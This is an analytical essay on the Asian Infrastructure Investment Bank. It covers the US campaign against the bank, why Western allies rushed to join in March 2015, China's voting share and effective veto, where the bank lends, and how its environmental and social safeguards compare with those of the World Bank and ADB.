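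American officials were lobbying against the bank before the first 21 states signed its founding memorandum on 24 October 2014. Albert and Kahn describe an aggressive, public effort that surprised many. Snell, however, found no public criticism from the White House, only reports that it was pressing allies to stay away. Much of what outsiders know about the campaign therefore comes from press accounts of private conversations.

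The public objections were about how China would run the bank. The US Treasury had doubts about labour standards and about whether the bank would match older lenders' safeguards, which are rules meant to protect the environment and the people living near a project. These worries had some basis in China's record. Chinese state lenders had attached few such conditions to their loans in Africa, and Snell cites a Brookings estimate that 70 percent of the contracts went to approved Chinese companies, most of them state-owned. A rich country thinking of joining could reasonably ask whether its firms would win any work from a bank in Beijing.

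In private, however, Treasury officials told senior South Koreans and Australians that the bank would challenge American dominance of development finance, according to an October 2014 New York Times report cited in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024). China could answer the public objections by writing good rules, but that would not answer the private one, because a well-run bank would threaten American dominance more than a badly run one. An ally that heard both objections had reason to doubt that better rules would ever satisfy Washington.

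Jin Liqun, who was preparing the bank, tried unsuccessfully to get the American ambassador in Beijing to soften Washington's opposition. He also publicly promised that the bank would follow international standards and tolerate no corruption.

Washington offered its allies little in return for staying out. The World Bank launched a Global Infrastructure Facility that October to help prepare projects for private investors, but this gave Australia and South Korea no more influence. Snell reports that Robert Zoellick, a former World Bank president, thought the administration should have engaged with China or at least proposed an "alternative solution". By March 2015 American officials were suggesting that the AIIB work in partnership with the World Bank and the ADB, according to Xiong's *Why everyone is joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*. Xi had already promised to cooperate with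 the existing development banks when he first proposed the AIIB.

The campaign worked for a while. Australia and South Korea stayed out of the signing in October 2014. Indonesia also missed it but pledged its support ten days later. Qian and colleagues suggest that American pressure may have caused Indonesia's absence.

### Three weeks in March

Xi's government had set 31 March 2015 as the deadline for applying to be a founding member. The running totals below follow Snell's timeline. The final figure of 57 comes from Callaghan and Hubbard's 2016 Australian National University working paper, *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*.

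| Date | New prospective founders | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October 2014 | China and 20 other Asian states | 21 |
| November 2014 | Indonesia | 22 |
| January 2015 | New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Tajikistan, Maldives | 26 |
| February 2015 | Jordan | 27 |
| 12 March 2015 | Britain | 28 |
| 17 March 2015 | France, Germany, Italy | 31 |
| 19–20 March 2015 | Luxembourg, Switzerland | 33 |
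| Final list | Australia, South Korea and 22 others | 57 |

Until March, China and India were the only major economies on the list. Then George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, announced that his country would apply, calling the bank "an unrivalled opportunity for the UK and Asia". In unusually open criticism of a close ally, the US government said it was wary of a trend of "constant accommodation" of China, which it thought was a poor way to engage a rising power.

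Britain was the first large Western economy to apply, and its announcement surprised Washington. Luxembourg may have announced its decision earlier. Gabusi dates that announcement to 11 March, while Snell dates it eight days later. Xavier Bettel, Luxembourg's prime minister, later called the decision "not an easy one".

France, Germany and Italy applied five days after Britain. That same day Washington softened its tone and said each government was free to decide. The Australian cabinet approved membership on 23 March, and South Korea also joined in time to become a founder. Taiwan applied too, but China rejected its application.

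On 31 March Lew, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States "stands ready to welcome" new development institutions, including the AIIB, provided they complement existing ones and share a commitment to high lending standards. China had taken 17 months to gather the first 27 prospective founders, including itself. The other 30 signed up within weeks of Britain's announcement.

### What the allies stood to gain

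Rich countries that joined usually said they wanted a say in how the bank would be run. Osborne promised that Britain would play a key role in making it accountable and transparent. This was plausible because the treaty was still unfinished. The prospective members' chief negotiators met five times between the October memorandum and the signing in June 2015, and a drafting meeting took place in Almaty, Kazakhstan, from March 29 to 31.

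"A seat at the table" was also a convenient reason to give Washington, since it presented defiance as a service to the West. But the Europeans did press for policies like the World Bank's, including on environmental and social risks, according to *Explaining Foreign Support for China's Global Economic Leadership* (Broz, Zhang and Wang, 2020). *Contesting Contested Multilateralism* (Knoerich and Urdinez), which used interviews, government statements and regressions, found that China gave Western countries a real part in designing the bank because without them it would have been a small club of Asian borrowers.

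Business was another reason. Osborne said openly that membership would give British companies the best opportunity to work and invest in the world's fastest growing markets. Callaghan and Hubbard also think that the G7 countries that joined wanted economic engagement with China, and Xiong points out that Europe's economic difficulties made this more attractive. Contracts from the bank itself can't have been the main attraction, and goodwill in Beijing was potentially worth much more. By January 2017 the bank had approved nine projects worth $1.7 billion in total, very little to share among companies from more than 50 countries.

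Britain and Luxembourg may also have joined partly to attract currency trading. People at the think tank behind the original proposal hoped the bank would spread the use of the renminbi abroad, which would bring business to financial centres such as London and Luxembourg. The evidence that this influenced either government is circumstantial.

Joining was also cheap. Members from Asia and Oceania hold at least 75 percent of the bank's capital, which leaves at most $25 billion for everyone else. Only a fifth of that was due in cash, so the 20 founders from outside the region owed at most $5 billion in total, or an average of $250 million each, though the larger economies paid more. They also pledged callable capital, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no multilateral development bank had ever had to call on such pledges.

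Joining also had limited political consequences, at least for the countries that Qian and colleagues studied. They examined US votes on World Bank projects, allowing for fixed differences between countries and between years. The United States became less likely to support projects in countries that had helped to found the AIIB, but only if those countries usually voted with it at the United Nations. Its support did not fall for founders that were politically more distant from it, or for friendly countries that joined after it had dropped its opposition.

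These votes were mostly symbolic, because the World Bank approves almost every project that reaches its board, whatever the United States does. The study covers only countries that borrow from the World Bank, so it can't show whether Britain or Australia suffered in some other way. No government could have known in early March how mild the reaction would be.

The decision was harder for Australia and South Korea. Both relied heavily on China for trade and on the United States for security, and Callaghan and Hubbard call their path to membership "particularly tortuous". The two countries also had more to gain than most European countries, since the bank would lend in their region and reserve most of its shares for countries there. The Philippines had signed up in 2014 despite its territorial disputes with China in the South China Sea. Callaghan and Hubbard argue that the bank's having many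 owners made it easier to keep membership separate from those disputes.

Finally, the American case against the bank looked weak. The heads of the World Bank, the IMF and the ADB had all welcomed it. Takehiko Nakao, the Japanese president of the ADB, said he understood the reasons for such banks and that they "should be welcomed". These officials had to be polite about a project led by one of their large members, but their statements made it harder to claim that the AIIB endangered their institutions. Washington had also been asking China for years to take on more responsibility. In 2005 Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, had urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system, and founding a multilateral bank looked like a reasonable way to do that.

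### Why so many joined at once

Most of these reasons were as strong in October 2014 as in March 2015, so they don't explain the sudden rush. The 31 March deadline explains part of it. Countries could still join later, but they would miss the drafting of the treaty and the extra votes reserved for founders. Before the deadline, a hesitant government lost little by waiting to see what others did.

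Each ally's choice depended partly on what the others did. Washington could punish one disobedient ally more easily than a dozen. Each rich democracy that joined also made the bank more likely to have decent rules, and the others could learn something about the risks from its decision.

A small model shows how this can produce a rush. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that American displeasure costs 12 units in total and falls equally on all the allies that join. If *n* others have already joined, the next ally bears a cost of 12/(*n* + 1). It joins if its gain from founding membership, *g*, is at least that large:

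g ≥ 12/(n + 1), or equivalently n ≥ 12/g − 1

The second form gives each ally's threshold, the number of others that must join before it will.

| Ally | Gain from joining | Others that must join first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2.4 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 11 |

At first nobody joins. A is the most eager, but if it joined alone, it would gain 10 and bear the full loss of 12. If A to E all joined together, each would lose only 2.4 and none would regret it, but they stay out because none of them wants to go first.

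If A's gain rises from 10 to 12, perhaps because a deadline is approaching or its finance minister wants more trade with China, A joins alone. This reduces the next ally's loss from joining to 6, so B joins, which reduces it to 4, so C joins. D and E follow in the same way. F stays out because, even with five others inside, it would lose 2 and gain 1. Raising one ally's gain by a fifth therefore increases the number that join from zero to five, although the other four value membership as much as before.

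Small changes can also stop the rush in this model. If C's gain were 3 instead of 4, C and D would both wait for a third ally to join, so only A and B would become members. If the harm from American displeasure were 13 instead of 12, A would not join and neither would anyone else. A campaign like Washington's can therefore look effective for months and then collapse within days.

The events of March 2015 partly fit this model. Washington rebuked Britain when Britain was almost the only major ally to have applied, and softened its tone once three more had done so. But New Zealand had joined in January, and no other close American partner followed for about two months. A more realistic model would give large countries more weight, since Britain's entry did more than New Zealand's to dilute American anger and make the bank respectable.

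France, Germany and Italy followed Britain within five days, so they had probably been considering it already. All four may have been responding to the same deadline or the same Chinese offer, rather than three of them responding to Britain's decision. Snell cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks with the Europeans shifted when China indicated it would not seek a veto in the bank. China's foreign ministry denied this, and China ended up with enough votes to block major decisions anyway.

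Knoerich and Urdinez find evidence for both explanations. China courted Western governments directly, but those governments also began to talk to each other more, and the decision to join spread among them. Britain's announcement probably affected when the large European countries applied more than whether they did. It may have mattered more to Australia and South Korea, which had already turned the bank down once and could now point out that half of the G7 had applied.

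### Which countries joined, according to the statistics

Yu Wang studied the countries that joined after the first 21, between the signing of the memorandum and the deadline. He used a probit model, which estimates how likely a country is to join in a given period, and a Cox model, which estimates how soon it joins. Countries were more likely to join if their neighbours already had. The threshold model predicts this, but neighbouring countries also tend to have similar interests, so they might have joined at about the same time without influencing each other.

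Wang also found that less democratic countries were more likely to join, as were members of other organisations led by China. The finding on democracy is compatible with the rush of Europeans to join, because most of the world's democracies did not become founders. Brazil was the only founder from the Americas. These results are averages over all countries, so they do little to explain why Britain or South Korea joined.

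PoliSciData's *Why Some Countries Joined the AIIB Early, Others Later* summarises a study that compared early members with late ones. The early members were politically distant from Washington, while the later ones were more often democracies, American partners or members of the ADB. In terms of the threshold model, the countries that joined first had the least to fear from the United States.

*Great Power Rivalry and Hedging* (2022) argues instead that countries deeply embedded in the American-led order were more likely to join because they had less fear that the United States would abandon them. This could explain Britain's confidence, but it fits Japan badly, since Japan was as deeply embedded as almost any country and stayed out.

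Wang also found that countries with too small a share in the existing financial institutions were more likely to join the AIIB, which suggests that China was not the only country with a grievance about the stalled IMF reform. Broz and colleagues found no similar effect, but they measured support for China's economic leadership, not AIIB membership. Their measure was the rank of the official each country sent to the Belt and Road Forum, a summit that Xi hosted in Beijing in May 2017. Countries with few IMF votes for their size were no more likely to send a senior official, but countries that had suffered more financial crises or more unrest during IMF programmes were more likely to do so.

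Both results can be true. A government may want another bank to borrow from, or a larger share of the votes in one, without wanting China to lead the world economy. Broz and colleagues chose not to use AIIB membership as their measure because some countries might have joined to pull the bank towards the existing rules.

The forum's guest list supports their caution. Italy was the only G7 country to send its head of government, and South Korea sent a lower-level official. China's foreign minister said the French and German leaders could not attend because of elections, so their absence may mean little. Still, two years after joining the bank, most of these countries were not siding with China more generally.

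### Japan stays out and Canada comes late

Japan said that joining would be premature until the bank proved it met international standards. Qian and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute the refusal to Japan's relationship with the United States. That relationship can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea and Australia were also close allies and joined despite hearing the same warnings.

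Unlike them, Japan had its own development bank to protect, the ADB. In the AIIB it would have been a junior partner to its main rival in the region. Japan therefore had less to gain from joining than South Korea did, and more to lose if the new bank did well. In the threshold model, Japan would be F, which stays out even when all the others have joined.

Canada applied in August 2016 and joined later. Its officials also spoke of having a seat at the table while the bank was being established. But by the time Canada applied, the members had signed the treaty and the bank had adopted its environmental and social rules, so Canada missed most of what the earlier applicants had hoped to influence.

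### Should the United States have joined?

Evan Feigenbaum, a former State Department official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, wrote that Washington's attempt to halt or marginalise the bank had "failed miserably". He and other critics argued that the United States should have welcomed the bank from the start, or later joined alongside its allies to help shape the bank's policies.

American votes alone would not have achieved much. Countries outside the region share about 25 percent of the votes. Half of that would have given the United States 12.5 percent, less than half of China's share and too little to block a major decision by itself. The United States would have had more leverage before the treaty was signed. If China was willing to adjust the bank's design to attract European creditors, it would probably have conceded more to bring in the world's largest economy.

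The best argument for staying out is that Congress was very unlikely to put new money into a bank led by China. By March 2015 it had left the IMF reform unapproved for more than four years, although the reform barely changed the total American commitment. Albert and Kahn add that even a willing Congress might have attached conditions that the administration could not accept, such as penalties for countries that manipulated their currencies. Joining and then failing to pay would have embarrassed the United States more than staying out. The other members would have had little reason to make concessions to a government that could not deliver its share of the capital.

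The United States also had some influence over the AIIB from outside. Older lenders helped finance six of the bank's first nine projects, and their safeguards applied to the projects they co-financed. Washington had votes in those lenders and had helped write their rules. Its allies inside the AIIB wanted similar rules for the new bank, and their efforts to get them cost American taxpayers nothing.

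These are good reasons for the United States not to have joined, but they don't justify asking others to stay out. If the allies had stayed out, the bank would have consisted mainly of China and countries hoping to borrow from it. Those members would have had less reason than the allies to insist on strict safeguards, so the problems Washington publicly complained about would have been more likely.

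Washington's campaign to keep its allies out makes more sense if its real aim was to protect American dominance. Without rich Western members, the bank would have had less money and prestige, making it a weaker competitor to the World Bank. If so, Washington was asking its allies to give up trade, goodwill in Beijing and a say in the new bank mainly to protect its own position. It offered them almost nothing in return, and it could not credibly threaten all of them at once.

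Kahn recommended in March 2015 that the United States drop its opposition, let others join and leave the bank to succeed or fail on its merits. Lew's statement at the end of that month came close to this. If he had made it the previous October, the United States could have stayed out without a public defeat, and Australia and South Korea could have taken part in the negotiations from the start.

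## Who controls the bank?

Most of the rich countries that joined said they wanted a say in running the bank. The treaty gave them a say, but it gave China a much bigger one. China can block the most important decisions by itself, although it needs other members' votes to pass anything. Loans need only a simple majority, so the other members could approve one over China's objection. But the directors have delegated most loan decisions to the bank's president, and both presidents so far have been former Chinese vice ministers of finance.

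### What the members signed

The bank's treaty, *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015), is dated 29 June 2015 and divides the bank's $100 billion of capital into a million shares of $100,000 each. Members pay the cash part of their subscriptions over five years. Poorer members can take ten years, or pay up to half of each instalment in their own currency.

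The treaty calls members from Asia and Oceania "regional members" and reserves at least 75 percent of the capital for them. Russia and Turkey count as regional.

Every member appoints a governor. The governors hold all the bank's powers and meet once a year. They elect twelve directors, nine for the regional members and three for the rest, to supervise the bank between those meetings. Each director casts the votes of the countries that elected them, so the regional members' influence depends more on how many votes they have than on their nine seats. The president runs the bank and chairs the directors' meetings, but votes only to break a tie.

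The treaty also forbids the bank to interfere in its members' politics or to let a member's political character influence its decisions, which must rest only on economic considerations. The World Bank's founding treaty of 1944 contains almost the same ban, although the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the clause as China getting its favourite language into the agreement. The clause protects authoritarian borrowers from demands for democracy and also forbids the bank to reward countries for being friendly to Beijing.

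Another clause bars the bank from restricting which countries' companies can supply its projects, so China can't reserve the contracts for its own builders, as its state lenders often did. The Lowy Institute points out that even companies from non-member countries can bid, unlike at the ADB.

### From shares to votes

A member's votes come from three sources. It gets one vote for each share it holds, and each founding member gets another 600 votes. All members also equally split a pool of basic votes, which always makes up 12 percent of the total.

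The calculation is slightly circular, because the size of the pool depends on the total and the total includes the pool. The treaty's schedule allocates 981,514 shares to the 57 prospective founders. If T is the total number of votes, then:

T = 981,514 + (57 × 600) + 0.12T

T = 1,015,714 / 0.88 = 1,154,220

The pool therefore contains 138,506 votes, or 2,430 for each member.

| | Shares | Founder votes | Basic votes | All votes | Share of capital (%) | Share of votes (%) |
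| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 297,804 | 600 | 2,430 | 300,834 | 30.34 | 26.06 |
| India | 83,673 | 600 | 2,430 | 86,703 | 8.52 | 7.51 |
| Russia | 65,362 | 600 | 2,430 | 68,392 | 6.66 | 5.93 |
| Germany | 44,842 | 600 | 2,430 | 47,872 | 4.57 | 4.15 |
| Maldives | 72 | 600 | 2,430 | 3,102 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The Center for Global Development gives the same figure for China, 26.06 percent, and calls the basic and founder votes "redistributive". They lower China's share by more than four percentage points and raise the Maldives' voting weight about 37-fold, but they leave China just above the 25 percent threshold for blocking decisions that need three-quarters of the vote.

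### What China can block

The treaty requires a Super Majority for the most serious decisions, which is at least two-thirds of the governors, holding at least three-quarters of all votes. The other 56 founders together would have had 73.94 percent, slightly too little to pass such a decision without China. The United States has a similar position at the IMF, where the threshold is higher and the US also has slightly more votes than it needs for a veto.

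| Majority required | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of governors, with three-quarters of all votes | Raising the capital; enlarging one member's stake; letting the regional share fall below 75 percent; electing, suspending or removing the president; changing the size of the board or making it resident; helping recipients the treaty does not normally cover; raising the limit on total lending; putting profits to other uses; suspending a member; amending the treaty; closing the bank |
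| Three-quarters of all votes, among the directors | Adopting major operational and financial policies; delegating powers to the president |
| A majority of governors, with a majority of all votes | Admitting members; creating subsidiaries; adding new types of financing |
| A majority of votes cast | Approving loans; approving the budget; most other business |

A few amendments, such as any change to the right to leave the bank, need the consent of every governor. The treaty requires less than three-quarters of the votes to admit a member, so China's votes alone cannot keep an applicant out. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service mistakenly listed admission among the decisions that need three-quarters.

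China's veto also covers policies that the directors class as major, because these need the three-quarters majority. The directors revised the policy on financial risk by that majority in December 2025, according to AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). China could also block a new environmental or lending policy if the directors classed it as major.

But a veto can only block decisions. To win a simple majority of all the founders' votes, China would have needed at least five partners, and five would have been enough only if they included India, Russia and Germany.

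Other members can block decisions too, but they need a coalition from which nobody defects, whereas China can act alone. The 17 European founders from outside the region together had 22.1 percent of the votes. With Australia they had 25.5 percent, enough to block a Super Majority. Any 20 of the 57 governors could also have blocked one, however few votes their countries had, because the other 37 would have been less than two-thirds of the governors.

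### How China kept its veto

Early in the negotiations, China offered to put up as much as half of the capital. Under the voting formula the members eventually adopted, a half share would have given China about 43 percent of the votes. If the other members' stakes had shrunk in proportion, China would have needed only India's and Russia's votes for a simple majority.

Some accounts of the bank still say that China provides half its capital. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2017 that China was contributing $50 billion, but China's subscription in the treaty's schedule is $29.8 billion. The schedule allots shares largely by the size of each economy, so China's stake fell as more countries, many of them rich, joined.

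China's share of the votes helps reconcile the press report that it had offered to give up a veto in these talks with the foreign ministry's denial. The treaty gives China no special right to refuse anything, so in that narrow sense it has no veto. But holding 26.06 percent of the votes has the same effect. China could easily have avoided this by letting other members take about 12,300 of its shares, or 4 percent of its holding, which would have left it with less than a quarter of the votes.

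A possible defence is that new members would dilute China's share over time. The treaty's formula gives the following results.

| | Members | Shares subscribed | China's share of votes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 57 founders, as planned in 2015 | 57 | 981,514 | 26.1 |
| End of 2016, with eight founders still to join | 49 | 893,480 | 28.7 |
| End of 2025 | 106 | 976,322 | 26.1 |
| If others took every remaining share | 111 | 1,000,000 | 25.5 |

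The membership has almost doubled since 2015, with hardly any effect on China's share of the votes. Basic votes always make up 12 percent of the total, so new members only split that 12 percent into smaller pieces. Most newcomers also bought few shares, and some of the original signatories took far fewer than the treaty had set aside for them. Brazil could have bought 31,810 shares, more than Britain, but AIIB's *Financial Statements 2025* show it with 50.

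The 2025 figure counts all members' votes, but members lose the votes attached to shares on which their payments are overdue. At the end of 2025, members owed the bank $204 million in overdue cash payments. Excluding the lost votes would raise China's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. Late payments probably also help explain why International Intrigue's *China’s development bank just got a tad bigger* put China's voting share at 26.6 percent after the bank's 2023 annual meeting.

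The last row shows that China would keep its veto even if the bank sold its remaining shares. To end the veto, the bank would have to raise its capital, which China could block. Even if China agreed to an increase, the treaty entitles each member to buy enough of the new shares to keep its proportion of the capital. Only a unanimous vote can change that right, so China will lose its veto only if it chooses to.

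### A Chinese president and a distant board

The president must come from a regional member, so a European or Canadian can't hold the job. The treaty requires the governors to elect the president by a Super Majority, through an "open, transparent and merit-based process", for at most two five-year terms. Jin Liqun, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, served two terms, from January 2016 to 15 January 2026. In June 2025 the governors elected Zou Jiayi, who had also been a Chinese vice minister of finance. The bank announced that her term would start on 16 January 2026.

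China can block the election or dismissal of any president, but it can't appoint one by itself. Its candidate needs the support of two-thirds of the governors, including other members with 49 percent of the total vote. Those members have helped elect two Chinese presidents in a row, and seem to be accepting a custom that the president will be Chinese, just as the World Bank's is customarily American and the ADB's Japanese.

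The president's nationality matters more at the AIIB than at the older lenders because the job has more power. At the older lenders, the directors live near headquarters, meet at least once a week and approve loans themselves. The AIIB's directors live elsewhere and gather for meetings. In 2017 they still approved every loan, but the treaty lets them delegate this power to the president, and they have since done so. According to the 2025 accounts, the president can now approve all projects except those in categories the bank's rules reserve for the board.

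The bank presents the president's power to approve projects and the non-resident board as advantages, listing both in a fact sheet among the marks of a "21st-century" development bank (AIIB 2026). Resident boards are expensive. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that they cost between 3 and 7 percent of an institution's operating budget. They can also slow lending, which is one of borrowers' main complaints about the older banks.

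Robert Orr, a former American director at the ADB, replied that a development bank's shareholders, unlike a company's, represent taxpayers and need someone at the bank every day to look after public money. His objection is stronger now than when he made it in 2016, because the directors no longer approve most loans. Staff in Beijing prepare a project and the president approves it there, so a director who lives in Berlin or Canberra may learn the details too late to change them.

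A determined group of other members could have blocked this arrangement, because delegating the power required three-quarters of the votes. Taking it back may be harder. The treaty requires the same majority for decisions on delegation, and if that includes withdrawing it, China could keep the president's delegated powers in place even if every other member objected.

China also has advantages as the host. It provides the bank with about 111,000 square metres of free office space in Beijing, along with premises in Tianjin. The bank says the premises come with no conditions on its lending. Its roughly 750 staff come from 82 economies, and under the treaty they owe their duty "entirely to the Bank and to no other authority".

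The accounts describe China as a shareholder with "significant influence" over the bank's financial and operating policies. Accountants use this term for a party that can affect an organisation's decisions without controlling them. The description is fair based on voting power alone.

### Where the loans go

If China used the bank mainly for its own benefit, one would expect large loans to China or its closest partners. The figures below, from the bank's accounts, show its exposure by region at the end of 2025. They include loans, undrawn parts of loans, and guarantees.

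| Region | Exposure ($bn) | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Asia | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Southeast Asia | 11.0 | 22.7 |
| West Asia | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| Central Asia | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| East Asia | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Oceania | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Outside the region | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Total | 48.3 | 100 |

China borrows little from the bank. Its government and state companies owed $1.68 billion, less than 6 percent of all outstanding loans, although China had supplied more than 30 percent of the paid-in capital.

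The best evidence against the view that the bank serves Chinese foreign policy is its lending to India. India has refused to join China's Belt and Road Initiative, largely because one of the initiative's main routes crosses territory that Pakistan holds and India claims. Yet India was the bank's largest borrower at the end of 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2021), the year Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border. The bank's recent projects in India include a 119-kilometre extension of the Chennai metro.

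India is also the second-largest shareholder, with more than a billion people and a good record of repaying its debts. A new bank that wanted to make large, safe loans would have looked there first, whatever China thought of Indian foreign policy. The loans to India show that China did not use the bank to punish a rival, but politics could still affect who gets a loan.

The bank's connection to the Belt and Road was stronger at the beginning. In November 2014 Xi said the bank's purpose was to finance infrastructure in the countries along the route, and in March 2015 a spokesperson for China's legislature said much the same. Chinese officials began to play down the connection in mid-2015, after the Europeans had applied to join. In June 2016 Jin said that the bank would support Belt and Road projects but that China had not created it solely for them.

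The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that the bank's projects were largely in the area covered by the Belt and Road Initiative. This is weak evidence that China directed the bank's lending, because a Chinese institute had counted 65 countries along the route, and almost any loan in Asia would have gone to one of them. It is stronger evidence that several of the first projects belonged to the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, one of the initiative's central schemes. The change in what Chinese officials said suggests that the new members had some influence, or at least that China thought they might object to a bank that existed to serve China's programme.

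The Institute for International Monetary Affairs (2017), a Japanese research body, found no significant evidence that the bank was centred on China. The finding carries some weight because Japan was the one large Asian ally of the United States that had refused to join, but the bank had made few loans by then. *China's answer to World Bank faces its next test*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, looks back over ten years and says that Washington was wrong to predict that the bank would become a diplomatic tool.

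Neither source settles the matter, and the regional totals don't either. A proper test would compare countries of similar size, income and creditworthiness to see whether those closer to China received more from the AIIB than from lenders that China does not lead. It would also have to account for what the loans pay for. About 23 percent of the bank's exposure comes from loans to governments for economic recovery and policy reform, many of them made during the Covid-19 pandemic. This money is hard to trace because a government that receives it can use other funds to repay its creditors, including Chinese state banks. China could therefore benefit from a loan even if no Chinese company worked on anything it financed.

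### Taiwan, Russia and Canada

Taiwan is the clearest case of China getting its way. As a full member of the ADB, Taiwan would ordinarily qualify to join. China rejected Taiwan's application to be a founder and said Taiwan could become an ordinary member only if China's finance ministry applied on its behalf, under an "appropriate name". The treaty supports this demand if one accepts China's claim to the island, because it requires the member responsible for a non-sovereign applicant's foreign relations to present or agree to the application. Hong Kong joined on that basis. Taiwan's government said it would apply only if it could do so with "equality and dignity", and it gave up in April 2016.

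China did not need its voting share to win, because other members had little reason to resist. Most of them do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and few would have risked a dispute with the largest shareholder before the bank had opened.

The bank departed from Chinese foreign policy in March 2022. A week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its management, led by a president from China, put all activities relating to Russia and Belarus on hold and under review. China was opposing Western sanctions at the time, and Russia was the bank's third-largest shareholder.

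The most likely reason is that the bank needed to keep borrowing cheaply. At the end of 2025 it owed its lenders $39.1 billion, 59 percent of it in US dollars and only 8 percent in renminbi. It raises most of its funds through bonds registered with the American securities regulator. Business with Russia could have brought it into conflict with sanctions and put its top credit rating at risk. China had an interest in avoiding that too, since the bank would be of little use if it could not borrow cheaply. The episode shows that the people who buy the bank's bonds can limit what it does, even though they have no votes and the United States never joined.

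The hold did not affect Russia's rights as a shareholder. Russia still has its 65,362 shares and nearly 6 percent of the votes, and the bank still listed both countries as members in January 2026. The bank can suspend a member's rights only if the member fails to meet an obligation to the bank and a Super Majority votes for suspension. China could have blocked any attempt to suspend Russia.

Canada's dispute with the bank was about influence that would not show up in votes or loan figures. The bank approved Canada's membership in March 2017 (AIIB, 2017). On 14 June 2023 Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's global communications, resigned and left China. He said that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank, that its culture was toxic, and that Canada gained nothing from membership. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, immediately halted all government-led activity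 at the bank and ordered a review.

The bank called the allegations baseless and announced the following month that it had found no evidence for them in an internal review. Freeland still extended the freeze indefinitely in December 2023.

Pickard had worked in senior management and could have seen things that outside directors did not. But the presence of party members proves little by itself, because almost anyone who has held high office in China belongs to the party. The question is whether they took instructions from the party, which would break the treaty's rule that staff answer only to the bank. The bank's review could not settle this for sceptics, because the bank had investigated itself. A resident board, or an outside investigator chosen by the directors, would have been more convincing.

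Canada's freeze put little pressure on the bank. Canada has about 1 percent of the votes, too few to affect most decisions, and had already paid, or was due to pay, most of its $199 million cash subscription. The other large Western members, including Germany, France, Britain and Australia, stayed. Two years after Pickard resigned, the governors elected another Chinese president.

Canada has not withdrawn either. It still held all 9,954 of its shares at the end of 2025, and the bank listed it as a member in January 2026. A member that wants to leave must give at least six months' notice, after which the bank buys back its shares at book value. The former member remains liable for its part of any losses on loans the bank made while it belonged. Canada would also lose its vote on the rules it was complaining about.

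## How closely do its lending standards match those of the older lenders?

Before the bank opened, the US Treasury doubted that its safeguards would be as strict as those of the World Bank and the ADB. Campaign groups, which had a draft by late 2015, worried more about enforcement. NGO Forum on ADB (2015), a network of Asian organisations that monitors development banks, objected that the draft did not clearly bind the bank and its borrowers, fell short of a commitment to "do no harm", and gave people no guaranteed way to hold the bank to account.

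On paper, the AIIB's rules are close to those of the older lenders, though weaker in a few places, so the Treasury was mostly wrong. The campaigners were nearer the truth, because the bank's complaints body had not accepted any cases ten years after the bank opened.

### The rules on paper

The bank adopted its Environmental and Social Framework in February 2016, a month after it opened, and has amended it four times. The current text, AIIB's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), contains a binding policy, three standards for borrowers and a list of activities the bank will not finance.

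Under the framework, bank staff first categorize an ordinary project by its riskiest component. Category A is for projects likely to do significant harm that is irreversible, cumulative, diverse or unprecedented. Category B is for limited and manageable harm, and Category C is for little or none. The borrower then studies the likely effects, and for a Category A project it must compare the plan with alternatives, including not building at all. It must avoid harm where it can, reduce the harm it can't avoid, and compensate for the rest where feasible. It publishes the draft study and consults the people affected, and the bank reviews the results before deciding on the loan. The loan agreement lists the measures the borrower has promised, and the borrower reports on them at least once a year.

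The World Bank and the ADB follow much the same sequence. The individual rules compare like this:

| | AIIB (framework of 2016, amended to 2024) | World Bank (framework of 2016, in force since 2018) | ADB (policy of 2009, with a new framework due from January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories | A, B, C, and FI for loans through other financial firms | High, Substantial, Moderate, Low | A, B, C and FI, then the World Bank's four levels |
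| Standards for borrowers | 3 | 10 | 3 areas, then 10 standards |
| Resettlement | Restore or improve livelihoods; help people without legal title, but do not pay them for the land | Same | Same |
| Indigenous peoples | Consultation and broad community support | Consent | Consent |
| Draft studies public before approval | 60 days for Category A, 30 for Category B | No fixed period, but in practice 120 days for the riskiest projects | 120 days for the riskiest projects under the 2009 policy |
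| Who can complain | Two or more people, after trying both the project's complaints desk and the bank's management | Two or more people, after trying management | Two or more people, after trying ADB staff |
| Coal power | Excluded, in writing since 2022 | New plants only in rare cases since 2013 | New plants excluded since 2021 |

Where the AIIB's rules differ from the World Bank's, they often resemble the World Bank's previous ones. The World Bank used to sort projects into categories A, B and C, as the AIIB does, and its old policy on indigenous peoples asked for consultation and broad community support. The World Bank approved its new rules in August 2016, six months after the AIIB adopted its own framework. The ADB is now moving to the four risk levels that the World Bank uses, according to an ADB presentation (2026).

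The AIIB's three standards, on environmental and social assessment, resettlement, and indigenous peoples, address nearly the same subjects as the ADB's 2009 policy. The gap between three standards and ten is smaller than it looks because the AIIB's first standard also covers working conditions, health and safety, and dams.

The difference between consultation and consent is also smaller than it sounds. The AIIB requires consultation and broad support if a project would affect land that indigenous people traditionally own or use, make them move, or significantly damage their cultural resources. The World Bank requires consent in the same three situations. But both banks look for a community's collective support, which need not be unanimous. If the AIIB cannot establish that support, it must remove the relevant activities from the project. A community can therefore refuse under either set of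 rules, at least on paper.

Campaigners still care about the word "consent" because the United Nations declaration on indigenous rights uses it, and communities can appeal to that declaration. When AIIB asked outsiders about revising its framework, it recorded "a variety of views" on replacing consultation with consent, and it kept consultation. It may apply consent where a country's own law requires it.

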